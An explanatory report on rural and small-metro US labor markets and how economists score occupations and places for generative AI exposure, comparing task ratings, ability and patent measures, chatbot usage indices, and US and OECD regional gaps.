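# Rural and small-metro labor markets under generative AI exposure

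## What work do people do in rural areas and small cities, and why ask about AI there?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material on request. Economists expect it to change office work more than manual work because it works mainly with language and information. They have scored hundreds of occupations by how much of each one AI could do. Based on those scores, rural counties and most small cities in the United States are less exposed than large metropolitan areas. AI may have little effect on these places, or the scores may measure their exposure poorly. Judging between these explanations requires knowing which places count as rural and what people in rural areas and small cities do for a living.

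### Which places count as rural

US researchers usually sort whole counties, because federal agencies publish employment and income figures for every county each year. The main division, between metropolitan and nonmetropolitan counties, comes from the White House Office of Management and Budget and is explained in *Rural Classifications*, a guide from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. A metropolitan area consists of one or more central counties containing an urban area of at least 50,000 people, plus outlying counties where at least 25 percent of workers commute to the center or commuters from the center fill at least 25 percent of jobs. All other counties are nonmetropolitan. Those that form a labor market around a town of 10,000 to 49,999 people are micropolitan, and the rest are "noncore". Researchers often use "rural" for all nonmetropolitan counties.

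USDA's Rural-Urban Continuum Codes divide the same map more finely, into nine classes listed in the Southern Rural Development Center's *USDA ERS Releases Updated Rural-Urban Continuum Codes for U.S. Counties* (2024). Code 1 covers metropolitan areas of a million people or more, code 2 those of 250,000 to a million, and code 3 those under 250,000, which are the small metros. Codes 4 to 9 cover nonmetropolitan counties, from those with 20,000 or more urban residents down to those with fewer than 5,000, and separate counties of each size by whether they border a metropolitan area. Under the previous edition of the codes, USDA Economic Research Service counted 356 small-metro counties with 28.3 million residents in 2010. Nonmetropolitan counties had 46.2 million in 2024, so the two groups together hold more than a fifth of Americans.

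The Census Bureau defines "rural" differently, by settlement density rather than county lines. Its definition covers open country and settlements with fewer than 5,000 residents and fewer than 2,000 housing units. By that definition, the country had 66.3 million rural residents in 2020, compared with 46 million people in nonmetropolitan counties. By the bureau's count, 56 percent of Census-rural residents live in metropolitan counties, and 36 percent of nonmetropolitan residents live in urban areas. For example, a family on a farm an hour outside Atlanta may count as rural in Census data but as metropolitan in nearly every study of local labor markets.

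Population cut-offs also differ between classifications and change over time. Cromartie notes in a survey of definitions that one federal program for water and waste grants treats any town of up to 10,000 people as rural. USDA's *Urban Influence Codes* split metropolitan areas only at one million people, so a city of 100,000 is in the same class as one of 900,000. The Center for Rural Policy and Development's *An update to Rural Urban Continuum Codes* found that 22 Minnesota counties changed class between 2013 and 2023, 19 of them toward the rural end, and that some moved only because the thresholds had changed.

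The definition of "rural" affects AI statistics. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that 32.9 percent of working-age people use AI in metropolitan counties, 21.7 percent in micropolitan counties, and 16.2 percent in rural counties. A study that grouped micropolitan and noncore counties together as rural, as USDA does, would report a higher rural figure from the same data.

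### What people there do for a living

The Census Bureau measures rural employment by surveying people where they live, while the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) counts jobs where the work takes place. The BEA total includes part-time jobs, second jobs and the owners of unincorporated businesses, as the Regional Economic Analysis Project's *Nonmetropolitan U.S. vs. Nevada Comparative Trends Analysis* explains. These differences partly explain why the BEA found 24.3 million nonmetropolitan jobs in 2022, although only about 20 million nonmetropolitan residents had work in 2024.

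Health care and social assistance employed 14.1 percent of nonmetropolitan workers in 2024 and manufacturing employed 13.3 percent, the two largest shares of any industry. These are the newest figures, from Census data in USDA's annual report, *Rural America at a Glance* (Farrigan, Sanders and colleagues, 2026). Over the preceding year, employment grew in health care but fell in manufacturing, agriculture and mining.

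The best sources for comparing these places with metropolitan areas use the job counts and are a few years older. They are an earlier edition of the same report by Davis, Rupasingha and colleagues (2022), the Federal Reserve's *Changes in the U.S. Economy and Rural-Urban Employment Disparities* (2024), the data published with that note, and a Federal Reserve follow-up from May 2024.

| Industry | Share of nonmetro jobs (%) | Share of metro jobs (%) | Source |
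|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, forestry, fishing | 7.0 | 1.1 | Davis and colleagues, 2019 data |
| Mining, oil and gas | 1.4 | 0.3 | Federal Reserve, 2021 data |
| Manufacturing | 10.6 | 6.0 | Federal Reserve, 2021 data |
| Health care and social assistance | 9.8 | 11.6 | Federal Reserve, May 2024 |
| State and local government | 13.1 | 9.1 | Federal Reserve, May 2024 |
| Federal government, including military | 2.0 | 2.5 | Federal Reserve, May 2024 |
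| Professional services | 3.4 | 7.7 | Davis and colleagues, 2019 data |

Farming is a small share of rural work, though estimates vary a little with the method. The Federal Reserve puts farm jobs alone at 5.6 percent of nonmetropolitan employment in 2021. A University of Missouri study, described in BEEF's *Majority of America's farm households now rely on jobs and income outside*, puts agriculture at 6.5 percent of workers in rural counties, down from 15.4 percent in 1970. Even farm families depend heavily on other work, with 82 percent of their household income coming from off the farm. Farming also extends beyond rural areas, with only 51 percent of US farm jobs in nonmetropolitan counties. In 2019 figures from Davis and colleagues, agriculture, mining and manufacturing together make up a little under 20 percent of nonmetropolitan jobs. The rest are in services, construction, trade and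 government.

Health care looks smaller in the table than in the 2024 Census figures, partly because the two sources classify public workers differently. The Census data sort most public workers by what their workplace does, so a nurse at a county hospital counts under health care and a public school teacher under education. The table's job counts put both under government. Because rural health care and rural government overlap, a study's choice of data can make either one look dominant.

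Government is a larger employer in rural areas partly because, as Davis and colleagues point out, long distances and sparse population limit economies of scale. A county of 6,000 people still needs a sheriff, a school and a road crew. *The slow public sector recovery following the Great Recession* (2023), a London School of Economics blog article, adds that public jobs became a growing share of rural employment as private jobs and residents left.

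Energy accounts for a small share of jobs nationally but is very important in some counties. In 2021, about 243,000 nonmetropolitan jobs were in clean energy and 239,000 in coal, petroleum and natural gas, each around 1 percent of the total, according to the USDA Economic Research Service.

Small metros are harder to describe because the comparisons above group them with the largest cities, which outweigh them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employees on nonfarm payrolls in States and selected metropolitan areas* lists individual places, such as Anniston-Oxford in Alabama with 46,900 jobs in 2024, but it leaves out farm work and gives no separate mining figure for a place that size. The metropolitan average is probably a poor substitute for small-metro data. The Daily Yonder (2023), a rural news outlet, found that by September 2023 small metros had recovered fewer of the jobs they lost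 in the pandemic than any other class of metropolitan county.

### Counties that depend on one industry

Rural counties also differ from one another in ways that national shares don't show. The USDA Economic Research Service's *County Typology Codes* (2025) sort counties by which of five industries they depend on. Of 1,958 nonmetropolitan counties, 495 depend on manufacturing, 329 on farming, 200 on recreation, 79 on federal and state government and 78 on mining, according to the agency's *Industry specialization varies across rural counties, favoring manufacturing and farming*. The largest group, 777 counties, depends on none of the five.

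A county can count as dependent on an industry even when most of its jobs are in other industries. The agency compares the industry's shares of the county's earnings and jobs with the averages across all five industries in all nonmetropolitan counties. Those averages are about 7 percent for both, with standard deviations of about 10 points for earnings and 7 for jobs. A county is dependent on an industry if the two shares together are at least one standard deviation above average. A county where farming provides 17 percent of earnings and 14 percent of jobs therefore just qualifies, though 86 percent of its jobs are outside farming. If several industries qualify, the agency uses the one with the highest score.

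The list of five comes from export base theory, the idea that a local economy grows by selling to outsiders. The theory is a sensible basis for studying farm or mining towns, but the list leaves out health care and local government, which runs most of the schools and county offices. Both are among the largest employers in rural America, and a county could get a third of its jobs from its hospital and school district and still appear as "not dependent". A study that compares AI exposure across these classes can show how farming or mining counties differ from others, but it cannot identify counties that depend mainly on health care and public payrolls.

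### What exposure means

Exposure is the degree to which AI could do or speed up the tasks that make up a job. *AI Exposure and the Labor Market*, a 2026 conference paper that reviews the field, distinguishes exposure from adoption, which is how workers and firms actually use AI. A bookkeeper whose employer has never bought an AI tool is as exposed as one who uses AI all day.

The jobs least exposed to generative AI are mostly physical. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) scores the exposure of job advertisements from 0 to 1. Dishwashers average 0.041, carpenters' helpers 0.052 and railway signal repairers 0.023, while writing and other digital work scores high. Schmidt and Seegmiller observe that earlier waves of technology mostly exposed middle- and low-skilled occupations, whereas AI mainly exposes white-collar ones. According to the agricultural economics magazine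 Choices, past machines took over physical tasks in farming, while generative AI supports reading, answering questions and making decisions.

A high exposure score does not mean that a job is about to disappear. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), which uses one of the standard indices to study the returns to schooling and experience, notes that the index does not distinguish between AI replacing a worker and AI making the worker more useful. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns policymakers that most studies linking exposure to employment cannot separate the effects of AI from other changes in the economy.

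### Three ways AI can change the demand for labor

Economists commonly break the effect of a new technology on labor demand into three parts, an approach closely associated with Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Their 2018 article *The Race between Man and Machine* models automation and the creation of new work as opposing forces. Suppose a rural hospital has ten billing clerks and AI halves the time each claim takes.

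- **Displacement.** If the number of claims stays the same, the hospital needs five clerks. AI has taken over tasks that people did, and demand for their labor falls.
- **Higher output from higher productivity.** Billing now costs less. The hospital may spend the savings on a clinic that it could not afford before and hire nurses and receptionists for it. Lower costs can also mean lower prices and more customers, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do.
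- **New tasks.** Somebody has to check the claims that AI prepares, handle the ones it gets wrong and deal with insurers who dispute them. Some of this work did not exist before.

The net effect depends on the size of each part, which an exposure score does not measure separately. In rural industries, technology has sometimes reduced employment and sometimes increased it. According to the Federal Reserve, US farm employment fell from 3.1 million to 2.6 million jobs between 2000 and 2021 while the value of farm production rose from $331 billion to $478 billion, so growth in output did not make up for the labor that technology saved. Davis and colleagues report that rural mining employment nearly doubled between 2001 and 2014 as new drilling methods opened up more oil and gas wells, then lost much of that gain because producing wells needed far fewer people on site.

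The three effects may also occur in different places. Displacement happens where the clerk works, but the gains from higher productivity may go to shareholders or customers in another state, and new tasks may appear where specialists already cluster. The Federal Reserve notes that high-skill occupations have become more concentrated in dense areas over the past 50 years, and that 21.1 percent of nonmetropolitan adults had a bachelor's degree in 2021, compared with 35.6 percent in metropolitan areas. If AI's new jobs follow the same pattern, a rural county could lose work to AI and gain little in return, even if the country as a whole benefited. Nobody has yet established that they will, but the possibility is a reason to study small places separately.

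### The puzzle

*The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the usual finding that rural regions score higher than urban ones on exposure to older kinds of automation (0.69 against 0.52) and lower on exposure to AI (0.45 against 0.61). This is roughly what one would expect, since rural areas have more factory and farm jobs and fewer consultants and bankers.

But researchers built the indices to describe the national workforce. Most start from O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation as national averages, so an occupation gets the same score everywhere. The office manager of a 15-person county government, who may also run payroll, take the minutes and answer the phone, gets the same score as an office manager at a large insurance company. Yao and Shanoyan (2026), who study AI exposure in farming and food labor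 markets, note that the detailed occupation data behind most indices are not consistently available for counties, particularly rural ones, so they had to build their own measure from broad occupation groups. A low rural score therefore reflects both a real difference in the kinds of jobs people hold and an assumption that each job is the same everywhere.

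## How is an occupation given an AI exposure score?

Researchers score an occupation by splitting it into parts, judging how much of each part AI could do or speed up, and averaging the results. The parts come from O\*NET, which lists each occupation's tasks, links them to broader work activities that many occupations share, and rates how much each job calls for abilities such as memory, hearing or strength. Researchers differ in which parts they score and in their evidence of what AI can do, which may be expert judgment, survey answers, patents or records of what people ask chatbots.

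### Rating tasks

One of the most widely used measures comes from four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took 19,265 tasks and 2,087 work activities from O\*NET. For each one they asked whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that reads and writes text, would let an average worker finish in half the time or less with no loss of quality. There are three main labels:

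- E0 means that the model would not save that much time, or would lower the quality of the work.
- E1 means that the model alone, through a chat window, would save at least half the time.
- E2 means that the model alone would not save half the time, but software built on top of it could.

A separate label covered tasks that need a system able to read or create images, and the researchers merged it into E2.

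Raters are instructed to assume an AI model from early 2023 that takes in 2,000 words at a time and has no information from the past year. They also assume that the worker has a laptop and any software or computer hardware the task mentions, but no other physical tools. Tasks that need a lot of face-to-face contact get E0 (no exposure), as does repairing equipment, because it is manual work. People who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models labeled most of the activities, and the researchers labeled the plainly physical ones themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4 labeled every task separately, and its labels often differed from the human ones.

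To score an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues take the share of its tasks with the label E1 and add half the share with the label E2:

exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

Tasks labeled "core" in O\*NET count twice as much as those labeled "supplemental". For example, a municipal clerk might have six tasks (the tasks and labels here are invented).

| Task | Weight | Label | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write up council minutes | 2 (core) | E1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
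| Answer residents' questions about local rules | 2 (core) | E2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Issue licenses and permits | 2 (core) | E2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Run the polling place on election day | 2 (core) | E0 | 0 |
| Draft public notices | 1 (supplemental) | E1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Carry old files to storage | 1 (supplemental) | E0 | 0 |

The points add up to 5 and the weights to 10, so the clerk scores 0.5. Eloundou and colleagues also report a lower score that counts only E1 tasks, which would give the clerk 0.3, and a higher one that counts E2 tasks in full, which would give 0.7. The middle score counts E2 tasks at half weight as a compromise, because someone has to buy or build the software before those tasks get faster. Based on the human labels, the average occupation scored 0.14 on the low version, 0.30 on the middle one and 0.46 on the high one. Later studies mostly use the middle version.

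The formula counts tasks, not hours, so a clerk who spends 20 hours a week issuing licenses and one hour writing minutes gets the same score as a clerk who does the reverse. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that AI could replace half a clerk or save half the clerk's time.

The ratings are also dated. Raters gave E2 to tasks that involved summarizing more than 2,000 words or looking up recent facts. Ordinary chat assistants now do both, so applying the same rubric today would probably move many tasks from E2 to E1.

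This measure excludes robots and machinery. Eloundou and colleagues list 34 occupations in which neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks. Several are in rural industries: agricultural equipment operators, roof bolters in mines, roustabouts on oil and gas fields, wellhead pumpers, and slaughterers and meat packers.

### Matching AI to human abilities

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans proposed a different method in 2018, before today's chatbots existed, and published their best-known scores in 2021. They scored abilities instead of tasks. O\*NET describes every job in terms of the same 52 abilities, including written comprehension, finger dexterity and stamina.

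According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' August 2026 guide, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, survey respondents judged whether each of ten AI applications, including image recognition, translation and language modeling, relates to the abilities that people need at work. The data date from 2020. Combining the answers gives each ability an exposure score. An occupation's score is the average across its abilities, with more weight on those that matter more in the job. Suppose that written comprehension scores 8 and trunk strength scores 1. A job that relies equally on the two gets 4.5, and a job in which comprehension counts three times as much gets 6.25.

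The Felten scores have no natural zero. They ranged from 1.42 to 6.54 when Eloundou and colleagues compared earlier measures with their own. The scores can be used to rank jobs by how much they overlap with AI, but not to measure how much of a job AI could do.

The index by Felten, Raj and Seamans covers more kinds of AI than text models, but leaves out robots. Its main weakness is that it scores the abilities an occupation requires rather than the specific tasks workers do. A mine inspector and a novelist both need written comprehension, so AI that reads well raises both scores, whether or not it helps with inspecting mines. This may be why Eloundou and colleagues found almost no relationship between the Felten scores and their own after controlling for the other measures. Felten, Raj and Seamans released a version for language models such as ChatGPT in 2023.

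### Comparing jobs with patents

Patents describe what inventors expect a technology to do. In a 2020 paper, the economist Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with the wording of O\*NET tasks, looking for verb-noun pairs that appear in both. For example, if many AI patents describe detecting defects, an inspector whose tasks include detecting defects gets a high score.

Webb gave each occupation three scores, one each from patents on robots, software and AI. Each score is a rank from 1 to 100. A robot score of 90 means that robot patents overlap more with that job than with about nine in ten others, not that robots could do 90 percent of it. The AI patents predate ChatGPT, so they mostly describe older kinds of machine learning.

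Webb's robot score is the only measure described here that counts machinery, and occupations that score high on it tend to score low on language-model exposure. Holding the other measures constant, Eloundou and colleagues estimate that an occupation at the top of Webb's robot ranking scores about 0.37 lower on their language-model scale than one at the bottom, a large gap given that the average occupation scores around 0.3. A rural study that uses only a language-model score therefore leaves out the kind of technology that has mattered most in farming and factories.

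### Counting what people use AI for

Ratings, surveys and patents all concern what AI might do. Since 2025, AI companies have also published figures on what people do with it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, started its Economic Index that year. Its researchers use Claude to match conversations to O\*NET tasks and report how much of Claude's use goes to each task. They also separate automation, in which people hand the work over, from augmentation, in which they do it with Claude's help. The index measures use by task, and giving each occupation a score took a further step.

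In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory introduced a measure for Anthropic called observed exposure in *Labor market impacts of AI*. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as one that a language model could speed up and people bring it to Claude often enough as part of their work. Automated use counts in full and augmentation counts half. The occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the share of working time each takes.

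Suppose the invented clerk spends 10 percent of the week on minutes and 5 percent on public notices. People often use Claude to help write minutes, and businesses have it produce notices automatically, but few ask it about permits or local rules. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.10, compared with 0.5 from the task ratings.

Anthropic finds that language models could speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but that Claude's use covers only 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers are at 67 percent. Thirty percent of US workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, score zero because their tasks hardly appear in the usage records.

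A low observed score is hard to interpret, because it may mean that AI cannot do the work or only that few people have asked it to. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do it. Legal restrictions, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can all limit use. The score also depends on who uses Claude, and many users are programmers. One advantage of the observed score is that it is weakly related to the government's forecast of job growth from 2024 to 2034, while the Eloundou ratings alone are not. For every 10 points of observed exposure, forecast growth is 0.6 points lower. Because this is a relationship with a forecast, it is not evidence that jobs have been lost.

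Observed exposure covers only language models. Anthropic lists pruning trees and operating farm machinery among the tasks beyond AI's reach, but that may not be true of robots.

Microsoft's score uses broader units of work. In *Working with AI* (2025, revised October 2026), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues matched about 200,000 US conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot to 332 work activities that many occupations share, such as responding to customers' questions. The conversations took place from January to September 2024. An activity can match either what the user wants to do or what the AI does. If someone asks for help with a broken computer, the user is resolving a computer problem and the AI is giving advice on technology.

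Each activity in an occupation adds the following amount to its score:

coverage × completion × scope × weight

Tomlinson and colleagues score an occupation by multiplying four numbers for each of its work activities and adding up the results. Coverage is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05 percent of Copilot's use, and 0 otherwise. Completion is the share of the activity's conversations in which Copilot finished the user's task. Scope is the share in which Copilot showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Weight is the activity's share of the job, estimated from O\*NET's ratings of how important and relevant each task is. For example, if answering the public makes up 20 percent of a clerk's job and has a coverage of 1, a completion of 0.9 and a scope of 0.5, it adds 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.09, to the clerk's score. The final score is the average of two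 scores, one based on users' goals and the other on the AI's actions.

Copilot's completion rate varies little between broad groups of jobs, from 0.80 to 0.94, so differences in exposure scores between occupations come mostly from coverage, the share of a job made up of activities that people bring to Copilot often enough to count. Office and administrative work has 56 percent coverage and a final score of 0.26, while farming, fishing and forestry has 11 percent coverage and a final score of 0.06.

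Tomlinson and colleagues recommend using these scores only to compare occupations, because the ranking of occupations depends much less on the chosen threshold than the scores do. The scores do not mean that AI can do 26 percent of office work or 6 percent of farm work. They depend heavily on the 0.05 percent threshold, which the researchers chose because it separates occupations well. With a threshold of 1 percent, almost no US workers would have half their work covered, and with 0.01 percent almost all would. The ranking is similar to that of Eloundou and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.73 when larger occupations count for more.

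The Microsoft score is almost unrelated to pay, although earlier studies found that AI mostly affects well-paid work. Retail sales workers score 0.30, for example, while lawyers and judges score 0.17. Part of the difference is that earlier researchers often gave every occupation equal weight, so the millions of low-paid workers in shops and offices had little effect on the results. Low wages therefore don't necessarily mean low exposure in small towns, where a store may be one of the larger employers.

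Copilot cannot move objects, so the researchers removed physical tasks when they scored the AI's actions. They kept physical tasks when they scored users' goals, because a person may get advice about physical work. As a result, meat cutters rank higher than 79 percent of occupations on users' goals but only 6 percent on the AI's actions. Some of that difference may come from people cooking at home, since the data come from a free consumer chatbot that people also use outside work.

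### Six rural jobs in three indices

Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, combines several older measures into one exposure score for each occupation. The table below compares its scores, from *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), with two of the measures described above. Each Microsoft figure is an average for the wider group of occupations that includes the job.

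| Job | Any exposed tasks? (Eloundou and colleagues) | Microsoft score for the job's group, 0 to 1 | Digital Planet score, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm manager | Yes | 0.14 (other managers) | 20 to 86.7 |
| Farm laborer | Yes, except equipment operators | 0.06 (agricultural workers) | 20 to 86.7 |
| Roof bolter | No | 0.05 (extraction workers) | 0 |
| Nursing assistant | Yes | 0.04 (home health aides and nursing assistants) | 18.2 |
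| Medical records specialist | Yes | 0.10 (health technologists and technicians) | 94.1 |
| Municipal clerk | Yes | 0.33 (information and record clerks) | 20 to 86.7 |

Digital Planet's report lists the scores of its 20 highest and 20 lowest occupations. The jobs with a range are in neither list, so their scores should fall between the two.

The indices agree that physical work has low exposure. Roof bolters, who secure the ceilings of mines, and nursing assistants, who wash and lift patients, score near the bottom of every index that includes them. Digital Planet's scores run from exactly 0 to exactly 100, which suggests that the group stretched them to fill the scale. The roof bolters' 0 would then mean only that they ranked last, though the Eloundou ratings also show no exposed tasks for them.

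Digital Planet ranks medical records specialists tenth in exposure among 757 occupations, but Microsoft's average for their group is only 0.10. Most of the gap probably comes from the grouping. Records specialists work with documents, while many others in the group work with patients or equipment, including ophthalmic technicians, who score 0.007. A group average can also overstate an occupation's exposure. The municipal clerk's group includes 2.9 million customer service representatives, who score 0.41 and pull its average up to 0.33. A town clerk, who may also run elections, could score well below that.

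A rural study that has to use broad occupation groups, as Yao and Shanoyan's did, may give a hospital's records office nearly the same score as its nursing staff.

### Old ratings inside new indices

Studies published in 2026 still largely measure the AI of 2023 or earlier. Digital Planet combines the Eloundou ratings, the Felten scores and a 2018 rating by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of how well each work activity suits machine learning. It weights the three using a statistical method that finds their common pattern. For an occupation with all three scores, the weights are about 46 percent for Eloundou, 36 percent for Brynjolfsson and 18 percent for Felten. If a score is missing, Digital Planet divides that score's weight among the others, so two occupations' results may rest on different evidence.

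The Bureau of Labor Statistics also bases its exposure categories on older work. It first used the Felten scores to decide which occupations to study for its employment projections, and later updated them with the Eloundou ratings. In August 2026 it combined five sources. Felten, Eloundou and a similar task rating that another group of researchers produced with the older GPT-3.5 model measure what AI could do, while Anthropic's observed exposure and Microsoft's score are based on use. The Bureau ranks occupations by each source and takes the median rank within each of these two groups. An algorithm then sorts 831 occupations into four categories, from "low" to "very high".

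Using ranks avoids adding up numbers that mean different things, but a category then shows only how an occupation compares with others. If AI became twice as useful in every job, no occupation would change category. The agency warns that the three measures of potential reflect AI as it was no later than mid-2023, and that "low" does not mean a job is safe from future technology.

The two usage measures are newer, but Anthropic's still depends on the 2023 ratings. If Eloundou and colleagues rated a task E0, it adds nothing to observed exposure, however often people use Claude for it. The effect is small so far, because only 3 percent of Claude's use goes to such tasks. It could grow as AI becomes able to do work that seemed out of reach in 2023, and detecting that would require new ratings. None of the five sources includes robots, so an occupation such as tractor driver would stay in the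 same category even if every farm bought driverless tractors.

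## How much less exposed are rural areas and small cities, according to the indices?

By the usual measures, rural America is only a little less exposed to generative AI than metropolitan America. In the best-known estimate, the gap is 5 points out of 100. The gap between cities and rural areas in the European Union is about 15 points, partly because it was calculated differently. Some small U.S. cities score almost as high as San Francisco, while others are among the lowest-scoring metropolitan areas in the country.

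### How researchers score a place

Researchers score a place by averaging the scores of its jobs. They multiply each occupation's exposure score by its share of local jobs, then add up the results for every occupation:

local exposure = Σ (share of local jobs × exposure score)

Digital Planet illustrates the calculation with Abilene, Texas. The city has 50 chief executives, an occupation that scores 0.63, so they contribute 50 × 0.63 = 31.5 to the city's total. The total for all occupations is 31,890.5. Dividing that by the 63,940 workers whose occupations have a score gives Abilene an exposure of 0.50.

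A simpler example shows why rural scores are low. Suppose that all jobs fall into five groups (the scores and shares are invented).

| Group of jobs | Score | Rural share of jobs | Rural points | Metro share of jobs | Metro points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and extraction | 0.10 | 15% | 0.015 | 1% | 0.001 |
| Production and transport | 0.15 | 25% | 0.038 | 18% | 0.027 |
| Care | 0.20 | 20% | 0.040 | 16% | 0.032 |
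| Management and professional | 0.50 | 25% | 0.125 | 45% | 0.225 |
| Office | 0.60 | 15% | 0.090 | 20% | 0.120 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.31 | 100% | 0.41 |

The metropolitan area's larger share of managers and professionals adds 0.10 to its score, which equals the whole gap. Its larger share of office workers adds another 0.03, and its smaller shares of the other three groups subtract about 0.03.

The mix of hands-on jobs affects a local score much less than the share of office and professional jobs does. If a tenth of the rural area's jobs moved from farms to nursing homes, its score would rise by 0.01. If a tenth moved from nursing homes to professional offices, the score would rise by 0.03. A low local score therefore mainly reflects a lack of office and professional jobs, and a farming county can score nearly the same as a county with many hospital aides.

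Exposure scores also vary less between places than between occupations, because a place's score is an average across its jobs and every place needs teachers, clerks, drivers and nurses. The five occupation groups score from 0.10 to 0.60, but the two areas are only 0.10 apart.

### The gap in the United States

*The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*, published by the think tank Brookings in 2025, estimates that exposure is 5 percentage points lower in nonmetropolitan areas (30 percent) than in metropolitan ones (35 percent). The estimate comes from matching the Eloundou ratings for 738 occupations to government employment data.

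Brookings describes its local figures as shares of workers who could see generative AI change at least half of their tasks. But according to its method note, it averages occupation scores, as in the formula above. The 35 percent is therefore probably an average score of 0.35, not 35 out of every 100 workers.

The gap in exposure between metropolitan and nonmetropolitan America is small compared with the differences within some states. In California, exposure ranges from 42.8 percent in Santa Clara County, the center of Silicon Valley, to 26.7 percent in Mono County, in the mountains on the Nevada border. That 16-point range is three times the national gap. Brookings found much narrower ranges in North Dakota and Mississippi, which have no large technology or finance center to raise exposure in some counties.

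Population size alone does not determine exposure. San Jose scores 43 percent, but Las Vegas, a metropolitan area of more than two million people, scores 31 percent, about the same as the average nonmetropolitan area. Many jobs in Las Vegas are in hotels, restaurants and casinos, where people work with their hands and face to face. Brookings also lists Toledo, Ohio, and Fort Wayne, Indiana, among the less exposed metropolitan areas.

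Yao and Shanoyan (2026), in *Measuring AI exposure in U.S. agri-food labor markets*, present a second measure, which covers every US county. They scored the broad occupation groups in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. As with the first measure, scores fall as counties become more rural. They are also generally lower in counties that depend on farming, mining or manufacturing.

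Yao and Shanoyan compared their measure with an established task-based measure and found a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of state scores. This supports the state scores but is a weak test for rural counties. Most workers in most states live in or near cities, so a measure could misjudge exposure in many rural counties and still rank the states well.

### Why the gap looks wider in Europe

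The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, counts the workers in occupations above an exposure threshold instead of averaging scores. Its *Beyond automation* (2024) classifies a worker as "exposed" if AI could halve the time needed for at least 20 percent of the tasks in that worker's occupation, and as "highly exposed" if it could do so for at least 50 percent. Both measures start from the Eloundou ratings.

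Counting workers above a threshold usually gives a larger gap than averaging does. In the five-group example, the average scores are 10 points apart. With a threshold of 0.25, only the professional and office groups count as exposed, so 40 percent of rural workers and 65 percent of metropolitan workers are exposed, a gap of 25 points. With a threshold of 0.15, everyone outside farming and extraction counts, and the gap falls to 14 points. Because the method alone can change the gap this much, the difference between a 5-point gap in one study and an 11-point gap in another may come more from their methods than from the countries they cover.

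The OECD finds that, on average, 32 percent of workers in urban areas and 21 percent in non-urban areas are exposed. In the European Union, the figures are 36 percent in cities and 21 percent in rural areas. The gap exceeds 17 percentage points in some countries, including Colombia, Greece and Romania, but the OECD warns that countries define urban and rural areas differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

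These figures count only E1 tasks. When the OECD adds E2 tasks, about 70 percent of workers across the OECD are exposed and 39 percent are highly exposed. The highly exposed share ranges across regions from 16 percent in Guerrero, a state in southern Mexico, to 77 percent in Greater London. Because the E2 ratings date from 2023, the figures that include E2 are probably closer to conditions in 2026.

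In the European Union, the gap in exposure between cities and rural areas varies by country mostly because rural exposure varies. Leaving out Luxembourg and Spain, the most and least exposed, the share of city workers whom the OECD expects to be exposed ranges from 53.1 percent in Romania to 64.2 percent in Sweden, a difference of 11 points. The rural share differs by 31 points, from Romania at the lowest to the Netherlands at the highest. As a result, the gap between cities and rural areas is under 8 points in Belgium and close to 35 in Romania.

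Rural areas are probably less exposed mainly because of the work people do there. The OECD attributes most regional differences to industry and finds that only 5 percent of EU agricultural workers are currently exposed, compared with 71 percent in information and communications. Rural workers in the Netherlands are more likely than those in Romania to have office or service jobs. A single "rural" figure for Europe or the United States can therefore obscure large differences between local economies.

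### The reverse of earlier automation

In 2019 Brookings mapped exposure to older forms of automation, such as robots and business software, which mainly took over routine physical and clerical work. Workers in small towns, especially in the South and the industrial Midwest, were more exposed than those in large cities with many office jobs.

Brookings describes the geography of generative AI exposure as the opposite of that of earlier automation. Workers in San Jose, San Francisco and New York stand to gain the most and also face the greatest risk of displacement. Communities that earlier automation hit hardest appear better protected from displacement, but Brookings expects them to miss the largest gains.

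The OECD found a similar reversal using two measures. For older technology, it asked experts which skills and abilities machines could take over as of late 2021, and treated an occupation as high-risk if more than a quarter of its skills and abilities were highly automatable. Twelve percent of workers were at high risk, ranging from under 1 percent in Greater London to almost 29 percent in La Guajira, in northern Colombia. In 22 of the 28 countries with data for several regions, the capital region had the lowest share. For generative AI, London is the most exposed region in the OECD and La Guajira is the least exposed in Colombia.

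Regions with low exposure to generative AI were generally at high risk from older machines, but some score low on both measures. The OECD names Andalusia in Spain, Central Greece and Sicily as examples.

The older maps also reflect the machines of their time, and newer robots may be able to do more varied work than the ones that changed factories. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) scored 774 occupations on how closely the abilities they require match 16 capabilities that robot makers have or are trying to develop, such as gripping objects and moving over rough ground. The 20 most exposed occupations include logging equipment operators, truck drivers, fishing and hunting workers, and operators of some mining machines. Many of the least exposed are university teaching jobs.

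Sartor and colleagues build county scores by averaging industry scores, weighted by each industry's share of local jobs. Logging, mining and trucking score high for robot exposure, so a county that depends on them would rank near the top for robots and near the bottom for language models. The robot scores are an upper limit on what robots might affect, because they do not account for whether a robot can do the job today or whether an employer could afford one.

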